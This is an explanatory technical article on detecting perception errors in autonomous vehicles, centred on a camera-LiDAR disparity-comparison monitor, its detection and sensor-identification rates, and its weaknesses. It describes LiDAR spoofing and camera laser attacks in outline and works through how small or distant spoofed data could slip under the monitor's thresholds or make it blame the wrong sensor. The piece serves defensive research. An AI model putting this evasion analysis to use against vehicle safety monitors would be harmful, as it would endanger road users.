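# Detecting perception errors in autonomous vehicles with sensor fusion and reconstruction error

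## What a perception error is and how a monitor can notice one

Perception is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that turns sensor data into a list of nearby cars, cyclists, pedestrians and obstacles, each with a class, a position and usually a speed. The software rebuilds this list many times a second, and the vehicle steers by it. A perception error is a difference between the list and the vehicle's actual surroundings. The list may include an object that isn't there, omit a real one, or give an object the wrong class or position.

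Engineers can find such errors afterwards by comparing recordings with boxes that people have drawn around every real object. A monitor is a component that looks for errors while the vehicle is driving, without these hand-drawn boxes. Roboticists build monitors mainly to detect faults and strange road scenes, while security researchers build them mainly to detect attacks, but the two groups often develop much the same tests.

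### From sensors to steering

A camera records the direction and colour of incoming light at high resolution, typically 30 to 60 times a second. A single image gives an object's horizontal and vertical angle but not its distance (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*), so a car close by and a truck far off can fill the same patch of pixels. Software can estimate distance from learned cues such as apparent size. With two cameras side by side, it can also use disparity, the horizontal shift in pixels of one scene point between the two images, which is larger for nearer points. Darkness and glare degrade both methods, and blank surfaces give a stereo pair little to match.

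LiDAR measures the distances missing from a camera image. It sends out infrared laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the surface that reflected it is 30 metres away. The LiDAR scans 10 to 20 times a second, and each scan produces a point cloud, a set of measured 3D points. The points are sparser than pixels and have no colour, so LiDAR cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one.

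Radar does the same kind of timing with radio waves, and the frequency shift of the echo also gives an object's speed towards or away from the vehicle. It works in darkness, rain and fog, but its coarse angular resolution makes it poor at separating neighbouring objects or telling their shapes apart.

Researchers disagree about how well LiDAR works in bad weather. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need for Object Detection*, rate both cameras and LiDAR as poor in heavy rain, fog, snow and dust, and only radar as very good. Hallyburton and colleagues cite work in which LiDAR performed better than cameras in bad weather. This matters for monitoring because two sensors that fail in the same fog are of little use for checking each other.

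The data then goes through a fairly standard series of steps. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey, describes a chain that runs from perception through tracking, prediction and planning to control. Tracking links detections of the same object in successive frames. Prediction extrapolates where that object will go, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Localization runs alongside the chain and works out where the vehicle is.

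Each stage treats the output of the one before it as correct, so one perception error can cascade into a bad plan and a dangerous manoeuvre, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) warn in *SoK*. Errors don't always spread this far, because a false object that lasts for a single frame may never become a track. But tracking can also bridge the gaps in an intermittent error, and prediction can make a distant error affect the planner. Zhang and colleagues describe a fake moving vehicle at medium range. The prediction stage extrapolates its path into the victim's, and the planner brakes hard to avoid a collision with an object that doesn't exist. Their analysis leaves out end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands. A monitor that inspects detected objects can only be used with a design that produces them.

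### Four kinds of error on the road

Automatic braking in ordinary cars offers a clear example of a false object. Mazda (2019) recalled some Mazda3 cars because incorrect programming could make the braking system detect an obstacle that was not there and stop the car in traffic. The recall potentially affected 35,390 cars, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system, provides examples of missed objects. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in an inquiry into glare, airborne obscurants and similar conditions. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

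The best-documented case of a wrong class is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. Radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, using LiDAR data, it changed the class to "other", meaning unknown. The class then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before becoming "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds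 before impact.

Wrong position is harder to illustrate because manufacturers rarely report it by that name. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the nearest case, a collision in San Francisco in March 2023. A driverless Cruise car was following an articulated bus whose rear section had come to block the car's view of the front section. When the bus slowed down, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late. Cruise classified this as a movement prediction error, which is fair, but the effect was that the software placed the front section ahead of its actual position.

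The four kinds can overlap. Some fusion algorithms pair each object in the camera image with exactly one object in the point cloud, so an attacker who creates a false car also removes the real one. Hallyburton and colleagues classify this separately as a "translation" because the car has in effect moved.

### The same error from different causes

Needless braking alone reveals little about its cause. One cause is an internal fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* traces false collision warnings and false braking in Tesla cars to a broken communication link with a chip. After the link broke, the vision networks on that chip ran irregularly and could output wrong velocities for real vehicles nearby. Mazda's programming mistake was also an internal fault, though in software rather than in a sensor.

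Miscalibration is harder to notice because both sensors keep working perfectly. To combine LiDAR and camera data, software needs the exact position and angle of one sensor relative to the other. If a knock turns the LiDAR by one degree, a point 50 metres away shifts sideways by almost 0.9 metres, enough to put a pedestrian's points on the empty road next to her.

Unfamiliar conditions can produce the same errors without any fault in code or hardware. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) stress in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* that a neural network can execute correctly and still give a wrong answer because the input is unlike its training data. The Uber vehicle reported no sensor or system failure on its last trip, but its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

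An attacker can also cause perception errors by spoofing a sensor, which means feeding it false signals so that it records something that is not there. To spoof LiDAR, an attacker can detect the vehicle's laser pulses with a photodiode and fire pulses back after a chosen delay. The LiDAR times these pulses as if they were reflections and records points at the distance that matches the delay. Hallyburton and colleagues assume an attacker can place up to 200 such points in a scan, as earlier work had demonstrated. A cluster of that size can be enough to make a detector report a car.

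A braking system responds in the same way whether a perception error comes from glare, a loose bracket or an attacker. The cause makes a large difference to a monitor, because an attacker, unlike glare or a loose bracket, may choose a false signal specifically to pass the monitor's test and may target several sensors at once.

### Fusing sensors and checking them against each other

Most autonomous vehicles combine their sensors, a step called fusion, and it is tempting to think that fusion already does the monitor's job.

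In early fusion, the software combines raw or barely processed data before it looks for objects. It might project every LiDAR point into the camera image and pass colour and depth together to one network. This lets the network learn from both at once but requires precise calibration. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the finished lists. Under a typical rule, given by Khan and colleagues, the software projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the image and matches it with a camera box if the two overlap enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many designs fall in between. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one mid-level design, RADIANT, which extracts features from camera and radar separately and lets them interact before the final detection.

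All of these methods produce a single list of objects, so they have to resolve disagreements between sensors. Suppose the LiDAR detector reports a car 20 metres ahead and the camera detector reports nothing. A strict late-fusion rule drops the car, which is right if someone is spoofing the LiDAR but could cause a crash if the sun is blinding the camera. A lenient rule keeps the car, so it copes with the blinded camera but accepts spoofed objects. Either way, the list the planner receives doesn't record the disagreement. The Uber system resolved disagreements by prioritising some sensors over others and newer observations over older ones.

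A consistency check compares the same two sources, which should agree about a scene, and raises an alarm if they do not. The sources must be separate for this to work. Once early fusion has mixed pixels and points inside one network, there are no longer two separate results to compare, so a monitor has to take its data from an earlier stage.

Fusion still offers some protection. When Hallyburton and colleagues spoofed LiDAR points without regard for what the camera recorded, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms. But this protection depended on the attacker ignoring the camera, and the researchers later designed an attack that takes the camera into account.

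### Substitutes for the truth

Because the vehicle does not know the true scene, a monitor compares the perception output with a substitute that should resemble it. Methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

The most obvious way to check a sensor's output is to compare it with a second sensor's. In the basic example from Antonante and colleagues, a test compares the obstacles found by the LiDAR detector with those found by the camera detector and returns "fail" if the lists differ. If both detectors miss the same obstacle, the lists agree and the test passes. If the test fails, one of the detectors is probably wrong, but the result does not show which. Establishing that something is wrong is called fault detection, and finding out what is wrong is called fault identification. Identification usually takes several overlapping tests.

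When there is no second sensor to compare against, a monitor can use a model of normal data instead. Engineers train a network to reproduce data from ordinary driving, then measure the reconstruction error, which is the difference between a new input and the network's copy of it. A large error suggests that the input is unlike the training data. The cause may be an attack or an ordinary change in conditions, such as snow that the training data didn't include.

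The recent past works as a substitute because streets change gradually. Antonante and colleagues suggest testing that an obstacle does not vanish unless it leaves the sensor's field of view. A model can also forecast the next frame from earlier ones, and the gap between forecast and measurement is the prediction error. In Tempe, a test that counted changes in the object's class would have registered them from 5.2 seconds before impact, although this is hindsight and classes also change harmlessly. Comparison with the past can miss an error that is present from the start and persists, because the output looks stable.

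The last substitute is physical law. For example, a solid car blocks laser light, so a LiDAR should measure few points behind it, and a vehicle cannot jump ten metres sideways between two frames. Rules like these need no training data, but they cannot detect a false object that behaves like a real one.

Researchers also train monitors directly on a perception system's past successes and failures. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes this approach alongside the search for inconsistencies. This approach needs examples of known failures, and there is little reason to expect it to catch kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

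Tesla's cars have a "degradation detection system" meant to warn the driver when the cameras no longer work well enough. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it alerted the driver only immediately before the collision or not at all. Tesla's own analysis found that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was still gathering data on the problem in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

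### Scores, thresholds and two rates

Most monitors reduce their comparison to a score, a number that grows as the data look less plausible. The score might be the average difference between two sensors' depth measurements, or the reconstruction error of an image. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

Two rates describe the result. The detection rate is the share of real errors or attacks that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do. Take an invented monitor and 10,000 frames, about 17 minutes of driving at ten frames a second:

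| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a perception error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Frames without one | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is 90/100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is 198/9,900, or 2%, which amounts to about one false alarm every five seconds. These rates may differ on real roads. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

Over-sensitive perception can contribute to crashes. Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) concerns camera software tuned so cautiously that cars braked earlier than their drivers expected. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which a following vehicle hit the car from behind. Trying to avoid false alarms can do worse harm. Uber had programmed its vehicle to delay emergency braking for one second while the system verified the hazard, and in the Tempe crash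 that delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the aim as a monitor that makes the system safer without making it less available.

The same two quantities allow a more exact account of a single test. Antonante and colleagues give each test a detection probability $p_{d,i}$ and a false alarm probability $p_{a,i}$ for every fault $i$ that it covers. Writing $f_i = 1$ if the fault is present and $f_i = 0$ if it is absent, their "Noisy-OR" model puts the probability that the test passes at

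$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1-p_{d,i})^{f_i}\,(1-p_{a,i})^{1-f_i}.$$

With a detection probability of 0.9 and a false alarm probability of 0.02 for each sensor, the formula gives the comparison of camera and LiDAR obstacles about a 4% chance of raising an alarm if neither sensor has missed anything, 90% if one has, and 99% if both have. The last figure is wrong in the most important case, when both sensors miss the same pedestrian. The formula treats the two faults as independent chances to raise an alarm, but the sensors agree with each other, so the test raises none. Antonante and colleagues allow for other probability models and found this one effective in their experiments, but a monitor's designer has to know which faults the sensors share before relying on the formula.

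Measuring either rate requires recordings with ground-truth labels. Two public datasets are used throughout this field. KITTI contains synchronized camera and LiDAR recordings from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, with 2D and 3D boxes around the objects. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and adds radar and cameras facing in every direction.

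## Comparing cameras with LiDAR through depth

Checking a camera against a LiDAR requires a quantity that both can supply. The basic test by Antonante and colleagues used lists of detected obstacles, which include only what a detector recognises. Depth exists for every visible surface, including kerbs, walls and unrecognised debris. LiDAR measures depth directly, and software can compute it from the images of two cameras. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that compares the two sets of depth values pixel by pixel.

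Depth here means the distance straight out from the camera's focal plane. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) distinguishes it from range, the distance along the line to the object. LiDAR measures range, which is noticeably larger than depth for an object well off to one side, so LiDAR data must be converted to depth before it is compared with camera data.

### From a LiDAR point to a pixel

The conversion depends on calibration, which measures each camera's optics and the sensors' relative positions. The main values for a camera are the focal length $f$, which is given in pixels and sets the magnification, and the principal point $(c_u, c_v)$, the pixel where the camera's axis meets the image. For the LiDAR and camera together, the main values are a rotation $R$ and a translation $t$ that convert LiDAR coordinates into camera coordinates.

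*IGRecon4D* (2026), which describes a system for reconstructing driving scenes, sets out the steps. Software first moves each LiDAR point $p$ into the camera's coordinates:

$$(X, Y, Z)^\top = R\,p + t.$$

$X$ now points right, $Y$ down and $Z$ forward, so $Z$ is the depth. A point with a negative $Z$ lies behind the camera, and the software discards it. Each remaining point lands on the pixel

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_u, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_v.$$

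With a focal length of 721 pixels, a point 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right lands 72 pixels to the right of the principal point. At 40 metres ahead, it would land only 36 pixels to the right. The software discards points that fall outside the image. Where several points land on one pixel, it keeps the nearest, since a near surface hides whatever is behind it. It writes zero to pixels with no point. The resulting depth map has the same layout as the photograph, but most of its pixels are empty.

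The share of image pixels that have a LiDAR depth measurement depends on the sensors. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the station wagon that recorded KITTI, which carried four forward-facing cameras and a spinning 64-beam LiDAR. An average scan has about 120,000 points, but they cover the full circle around the car, so only some fall within the cameras' view. *Deep Convolutional Compressed Sensing for LiDAR Depth Completion* (2018) reports that 4% of image pixels have a raw LiDAR measurement, which is about 18,600 pixels in a 1242 by 375 image.

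### Depth from two cameras

Let two identical cameras point in the same direction with a distance $b$, the baseline, between them. Software first rectifies the images, which means warping them so that any scene point lies in the same row of both. A point at depth $z$ and sideways position $X$ then appears in the left image at $x_l = fX/z$, measured from the principal point. The right camera sits $b$ further to the right, so the point appears in its image at $x_r = f(X-b)/z$. Subtracting gives the disparity:

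$$d = x_l - x_r = \frac{f\,b}{z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = \frac{f\,b}{d}.$$

Geiger and colleagues give KITTI's baseline as approximately 54 cm. The focal length varies a little because they recalibrated the sensors after each day's recordings. *calibs.py*, a file with copies of KITTI's calibration matrices, lists a focal length of 721.5 pixels for 26 September 2011 and values between 707 and 719 for the other days. With the 26 September value, $f b$ is about 390, so the disparity is 39 pixels for a surface 10 metres away and 7.8 pixels for one 50 metres away.

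The hard part is matching pixels in the left image to pixels in the right, after which the arithmetic is easy. For the matching, Zhang and colleagues used PSMNet, a neural network that takes both images and outputs a disparity for every pixel of one of them. They preferred it to DORN, which estimates depth from a single image, because by their figures PSMNet's error was under 2% and DORN's was around 9%.

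A small mistake in matching matters far more at a distance. Differentiating the depth formula gives

$$|\Delta z| = \frac{z^2}{f\,b}\,|\Delta d|,$$

and *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) treats the disparity error $\Delta d$ as roughly constant for a given pair of cameras. Qureshi, in *Lab 9 (Stereo and Epipolar Geometry)*, a university exercise on KITTI images, has students work out what half a pixel of error does. With the values above, it comes to 13 cm at 10 metres, 3.2 metres at 50 metres and almost 13 metres at 100 metres. KITTI's LiDAR is accurate to 2 cm. The exercise then asks at what range the students would stop trusting the cameras for emergency braking, which is a fair question to put to a monitor as well.

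### Why working sensors disagree

Even with perfect matching, the two depth maps would differ because the LiDAR and the camera are in different places. On the KITTI car, the LiDAR sits 8 cm above the cameras and 27 cm behind them. *Unsupervised confidence for LiDAR depth maps and applications* (2022) gives the example of a cyclist in front of a distant wall. The LiDAR can measure a spot on the wall that the cyclist hides from the camera. When this point is projected into the image, it lands among the cyclist's pixels but keeps the wall's depth. This happens with every combination of LiDAR and camera, however accurate the sensors.

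*RePLAy* (2024) explains the geometry with an imaginary camera at the LiDAR's position, where no two LiDAR points overlap in the image. Overlaps appear only when the viewpoint moves to the real camera, and the deeper point in each overlap is the hidden one. Keeping only the nearest point in each pixel therefore removes some of the errors, but LiDAR points cover so few pixels that a point on a wall behind a cyclist often lands between the cyclist's points and is kept.

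Movement adds to the disagreement. KITTI's LiDAR takes a tenth of a second to turn once, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. To limit the effect, Geiger and colleagues triggered the cameras when the LiDAR faced forward. Miscalibration also adds to the disagreement. The one-degree knock described earlier would shift every projected point by about 13 pixels. This shift hardly matters on a flat wall facing the car, where neighbouring pixels have nearly the same depth, but along the edge of a vehicle it pairs the vehicle's LiDAR points with background pixels.

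So a monitor needs a threshold for how many disagreements between LiDAR points and camera pixels are normal, and it should raise an alarm only above that threshold.

### Two disparity maps and one score

Zhang and colleagues aimed to detect attacks with as few sensors as possible. They used three because that is the minimum needed to produce two separate depth maps. The three can be either one LiDAR and two cameras, or three cameras. In the LiDAR version, they label the LiDAR $S_0$, the right camera $S_1$ and the left camera $S_2$, and they use the left camera's image as the reference for both maps.

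PSMNet produces one disparity map, $DM_{1,2}$, from the two camera images. The software makes the other, $DM_{0,2}$, by projecting the LiDAR points into the left image and converting each depth $z$ to a disparity with $d = fb/z$, where $f$ and $b$ are the cameras' focal length and baseline. Both maps then give disparity in pixels from the same viewpoint. Comparing disparities instead of depths in metres suits the cameras' errors, because one tolerance in pixels can serve for near and far surfaces.

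The software compares the maps only at pixels with a LiDAR measurement. It counts a pixel $a$ as inconsistent if the gap passes two limits at once:

$$|DM_{0,2}(a) - DM_{1,2}(a)| > 3 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|DM_{0,2}(a) - DM_{1,2}(a)|}{\min\big(DM_{0,2}(a),\, DM_{1,2}(a)\big)} > 0.05.$$

Zhang and colleagues adapted this rule from KITTI's benchmark for stereo software. *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015*, the benchmark's page, defines a disparity as correct if it is off by less than 3 pixels or less than 5%, so an error must reach both limits to count as wrong. With KITTI's cameras, the 5% limit matters only when the smaller disparity is above 60 pixels, which corresponds to surfaces closer than about 6.5 metres.

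The monitor's score $E_{0,1,2}$, which Zhang and colleagues call the disparity error, is the fraction of compared pixels that are inconsistent. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\theta_{0,1,2}$.

To set the threshold, they compute the score for many normal samples, choose a false alarm rate $r$, and take the value that a share $r$ of the normal scores exceeds. With 1,000 normal samples and $r$ = 1%, for example, ten scores lie above the threshold, and with $r$ = 0 the threshold is the highest normal score. This procedure needs no examples of attacks, but $r$ is the false alarm rate only for the samples used to set the threshold. Geiger and colleagues recorded KITTI's raw data in daytime on five days in September and October 2011, so a threshold set on KITTI may give a different false alarm rate at night or in rain or snow.

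The alignment of KITTI's sensors probably also makes the normal scores unrealistically low. Geiger and colleagues positioned the LiDAR relative to the cameras partly by reducing the disparity error between its points and the output of three leading stereo methods, which is much the same quantity that the monitor measures. A car with an older calibration would probably show more disagreement in ordinary driving and need a higher threshold.

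In the three-camera version, PSMNet matches the reference image with each of the other two images. The software rescales one of the maps to allow for the different baselines, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

### Detection rates on large simulated attacks

Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 sets of sensor data from KITTI and corrupted them in software. To simulate LiDAR spoofing, they inserted a false block 1.5 metres high and 2.5 metres wide at a distance of 6 to 10 metres. To simulate a laser shining into a camera, they laid a round, soft-edged spot of light with a radius of 187 to 375 pixels over the image.

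Both attacks disrupted standard detectors. PIXOR, which finds objects in LiDAR data, reported the false block as an obstacle in 986 of 1,000 cases. For Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in images, the light spot cut average precision on cars from 84.62% to 61.53%. (Average precision summarises how many real objects a detector finds and how many of its reports are right.)

With three sensors there are seven possible combinations of attacked sensors, and Zhang and colleagues tested them all. For the LiDAR and two cameras, most normal scores were below 20% and most scores under attack were above 25%. For three cameras, nearly all normal scores were below 10%, and 99% of the scores under attack were above 12.5%. The average detection rates were correspondingly high:

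| Method | One LiDAR, two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison, $r$ = 0% | 99.46% | 99.94% |
| Pixel comparison, $r$ = 1% | 99.89% | 99.97% |
| Pixel comparison, $r$ = 5% | 99.91% | 100% |
| Object matching, overlap 0.5 | 65.32% | 67.17% |
| Object matching, overlap 0.7 | 59.54% | 63.39% |

The LiDAR version detected every attack in five of the seven combinations. It missed some attacks on the right camera alone and on both cameras together. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slightly better results with three cameras to comparing more pixels and using the same method for both maps. The layout of KITTI's cameras may also help. They form two pairs, with about 6 cm between the cameras in each pair, so any three include two with almost the same view.

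Zhang and colleagues found no existing method for detecting optical attacks, so they built object matching as a baseline. It detects objects separately in the data from two sensors and raises an alarm if the two sets do not match. Boxes must overlap by at least 0.5 or 0.7 to count as a match. According to Zhang and colleagues, this baseline does worse because an attack often covers only part of an object or no object at all. For example, a light spot on an empty stretch of road changes thousands of pixels without changing any detected object.

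That explanation is sound, but it also means that the pixel comparison detects corrupted sensor data, while object matching detects a corrupted list of objects. Some of the attacks that object matching missed may not have changed the list, and so caused no perception error at that moment. Zhang and colleagues also give no false alarm rate for object matching, so the 35-point gap does not show how the methods would compare at equal rates. An early warning of a corrupted sensor is still useful, because a light spot on empty road may cover a pedestrian a second later.

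A bigger reservation is the size of the simulated attacks. KITTI's images are 375 pixels high, so even the smallest light spot spans the full height and covers almost a quarter of the image if it lies fully inside the frame. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that existing spoofing could produce only a limited number of points, and they assume a more powerful attacker for the false block. At the average density of a KITTI scan, a solid surface the size of the block would return roughly 1,500 points at 10 metres and 4,000 at 6 metres, while Hallyburton and colleagues assumed an attack of at most 200 points.

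### Errors too distant or too small for the score

Two illustrations with KITTI's numbers show how an error can escape. They are calculations, not experiments.

Suppose an attack or a fault moves the LiDAR point for a surface 20 metres away to 10 metres. The cameras still give a disparity of 19.5 pixels, but the LiDAR map now contains 39.0. The gap is 19.5 pixels, or 100% of the smaller value, so the pixel is inconsistent under the rule.

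Now suppose the point belongs to a car 50 metres ahead, but the LiDAR places it at 80 metres. The cameras give a disparity of 7.8 pixels and the LiDAR map contains 4.9. The 60% gap exceeds the 5% limit, but the rule still counts the pixel as consistent because the difference of 2.9 pixels is below the pixel limit. Every LiDAR point on the car could move by 30 metres in this way without adding to the score. A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h would cover the true distance of 50 metres in 1.8 seconds.

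The same calculation for other distances gives the LiDAR readings that would pass if the cameras' disparity were exactly right:

| True depth | Disparity | LiDAR depths that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39.0 pixels | 9.3 to 10.8 m |
| 20 m | 19.5 pixels | 17.3 to 23.6 m |
| 30 m | 13.0 pixels | 24.4 to 39.0 m |
| 50 m | 7.8 pixels | 36.1 to 81.3 m |
| 80 m | 4.9 pixels | 49.5 m and beyond |

The last row has no upper limit because the rule would accept depths beyond 200 metres, which exceeds the LiDAR's 120-metre range. The top row is consistent with the tolerance of 80 cm at 10 metres that *Computing the Stereo Matching Cost with a Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) gives for a 3-pixel error on KITTI. The false blocks in the experiments stood 6 to 10 metres away, where the comparison is most precise.

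A tighter pixel limit would catch more errors at long range, but it would also count more of the stereo network's ordinary mistakes and raise the normal scores. Better hardware would help more, because doubling either the baseline or the focal length in pixels would double the disparity difference between 50 and 80 metres to 5.8 pixels, which the existing rule would catch.

An attack can also go undetected because it uses few false points. In a frame with 20,000 compared pixels, about 4% of a KITTI image, a normal score of 10% means that 2,000 pixels are inconsistent. If an attacker places 200 false points close to the car, all on previously consistent pixels, the score rises to 11%. Normal scores range up to about 20%, so a threshold near 20% would miss the change. The attacker would have to corrupt 2,000 pixels to reach 20%, yet 200 points can be enough for a detector to report a car.

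Averaging over the whole image dilutes the effect of a false object with few points. Object matching avoids this because one false car is a mismatch however few points it contains. A monitor could combine the two approaches by computing the share of inconsistent pixels inside each detected object's box, which would be close to 100% in a box full of false points. This would require a separate test for every object in every frame, creating more chances for a false alarm.

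Zhang and colleagues tested smaller attacks on 3,769 labelled samples from KITTI, with $r$ = 1%. When they varied the width of the false block from 0.5 to 2.5 metres, the detection rate rose steeply, nearing 100% at 1.5 metres. They placed the light spot on the left image only. The detection rate was low when the spot covered between 5% and 15% of the image, and passed 90% when it covered 23.71%.

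They regard these misses as acceptable because the smaller attacks barely lowered the average precision of two object detectors, PointRCNN for LiDAR and YOLOv3 for images. They argue that a monitor does not have to catch attacks that the detectors can withstand. This is reasonable for a faint patch of glare, but average precision is the wrong measure for a rare and serious error. It summarises thousands of objects, so a single missed car in the vehicle's lane hardly changes it. The tests also measured it only for vehicles. A false block half a metre wide and 1.5 metres high is about the size of a person, and if a detector reported it as a pedestrian, the average precision for vehicles would not fall.

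The monitor can miss attacks and faults that remove LiDAR points, because it skips pixels with no LiDAR measurement. If every point on a real car disappears, the car's pixels are left out of the comparison and the score stays about the same, even though the LiDAR detector may now miss the car. A monitor could count missing measurements as well, but dark paint, open sky and wet roads also return few or no pulses. The three-camera version avoids this problem because PSMNet gives every pixel a disparity.

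### Working out which sensor is under attack

To find out which sensor caused an alarm, Zhang and colleagues add cameras and look at the pattern of alarms, an idea they took from error-correcting codes.

Their system has one LiDAR, $S_0$, and $n$ cameras, $S_1$ to $S_n$, with $n$ at least 3. Each sensor has a hidden state $s_i$, which is 1 if the sensor is under attack and 0 if it is not. The leftmost camera, $S_n$, provides the reference image. For each pair of other sensors $S_i$ and $S_j$, the monitor compares the two disparity maps that they form with $S_n$ and records $e_{i,j,n} = 1$ if the score exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. The method then rests on one premise, the OR rule:

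$$e_{i,j,n} = s_i \lor s_j \lor s_n.$$

This means that a comparison raises an alarm if any of its three sensors is under attack, and only then. With three cameras there are three comparisons, and each possible attack on a single sensor gives its own pattern:

| Sensor under attack | $e_{0,1,3}$ | $e_{0,2,3}$ | $e_{1,2,3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $S_0$ (LiDAR) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $S_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
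| $S_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $S_3$ (reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $e = [1,1,0]$, the zero comes from the comparison of $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, so by the OR rule all three cameras are sound. The other two comparisons raise alarms, and the LiDAR is the only sensor in them that has not been cleared.

Lemma 1 generalises this step. If any comparison $e_{i_0,j_0,n}$ is 0, then $S_{i_0}$, $S_{j_0}$ and $S_n$ are all sound. To find the state of any other sensor $S_i$, the monitor looks up its comparison with $S_{i_0}$ and $S_n$. Both of those sensors have state 0, so by the OR rule the comparison equals $s_i \lor 0 \lor 0 = s_i$.

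Lemma 2 covers the case in which every comparison gives 1, raising an alarm. It assumes that at most $n-2$ of the $n+1$ sensors are under attack, so at least three are sound. If the reference camera were sound, there would be two other sound sensors, and their comparison with it would give 0, which contradicts the alarms. The reference camera must therefore be under attack, so the monitor removes it and starts again with the next camera as the reference. At most $n-3$ attacked sensors then remain in a system with $n-1$ cameras, so the assumption still holds.

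Zhang and colleagues tested the method on KITTI with three cameras, which allows for one attacked sensor. The average identification rate, the share of attacks for which the method found the right sensor, was highest at a designated false alarm rate of 1%:

| Sensor under attack | $r$ = 0% | $r$ = 1% | $r$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ (LiDAR) | 99.80% | 98.80% | 94.80% |
| $S_1$ | 96.40% | 97.00% | 94.00% |
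| $S_2$ | 93.40% | 97.60% | 94.20% |
| $S_3$ (reference) | 95.60% | 99.20% | 100% |
| Average | 96.30% | 98.15% | 95.75% |

Identification is more sensitive to the threshold than detection because it also requires some comparisons to raise no alarm. During an attack on the LiDAR, one false alarm from the three cameras turns $[1,1,0]$ into $[1,1,1]$, and the method wrongly identifies $S_3$. At $r$ = 5%, this should happen in about 5% of cases, which is consistent with the identification rates of 94% to 95% for $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$. An attack on $S_3$ should set off all three alarms, so a lower threshold can only help identify it.

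### What happens when the OR rule fails

Both lemmas are valid proofs about the OR rule, but the rule itself is an empirical claim. Zhang and colleagues drew it from experiments in which every corruption was large. Their tests with smaller light spots contradict it, since most of those attacks did not raise the score above the threshold. The two illustrations above also contradict it, as would an attack that altered several sensors but kept them in agreement.

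If an attack stays below every threshold, the monitor misses it. An attack near the threshold can be worse, because it can lead the algorithm to identify the wrong sensor. Suppose a small false object in the LiDAR data sets off the comparison with $S_1$ but not the one with $S_2$, so that $e = [1,0,0]$. This pattern is impossible under the OR rule, because the two zeros mean that all four sensors are working and the 1 means that at least one is not. The algorithm does not check for such contradictions, and applies Lemma 1 to one of the zeros. If it starts from $e_{0,2,3} = 0$, it clears the LiDAR and identifies camera $S_1$, which is working properly. If it starts from $e_{1,2,3} = 0$, it correctly identifies the LiDAR. A cautious design would treat an impossible pattern as a sign that the premise has failed, and report an alarm without naming a sensor.

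The algorithm makes the same kind of mistake when too many sensors are attacked. If an attacker corrupts both the LiDAR and $S_1$ in the four-sensor system, every comparison includes at least one of them and the pattern is $[1,1,1]$. The algorithm then identifies $S_3$ as the corrupted sensor and clears the two that are actually corrupted. Zhang and colleagues intend the vehicle to keep using the sensors that the method clears, so it would switch off a good camera and drive using the attacker's data.

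The limit of $n-2$ is also lower than it seems for a car with many cameras, because only cameras that view the same part of the scene can be compared, and most cars with a ring of cameras point them in different directions. Sun glare and dirt also count toward the limit, because they can corrupt an image in much the same way as a laser. Low sun can dazzle every forward-facing camera at once.

*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, 2022), a doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, uses other vehicles as the missing source of independent evidence. Nearby cars send the parts of their point clouds that may contain objects to a base station. The station turns each part into a surface, records its height on a grid of 10 cm squares and compares the versions from different cars. Preliminary experiments detected spoofed objects with what Zhang calls fair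 accuracy. The method needs at least three cars with a view of the same object and assumes that an attacker targets only one of them at a time.

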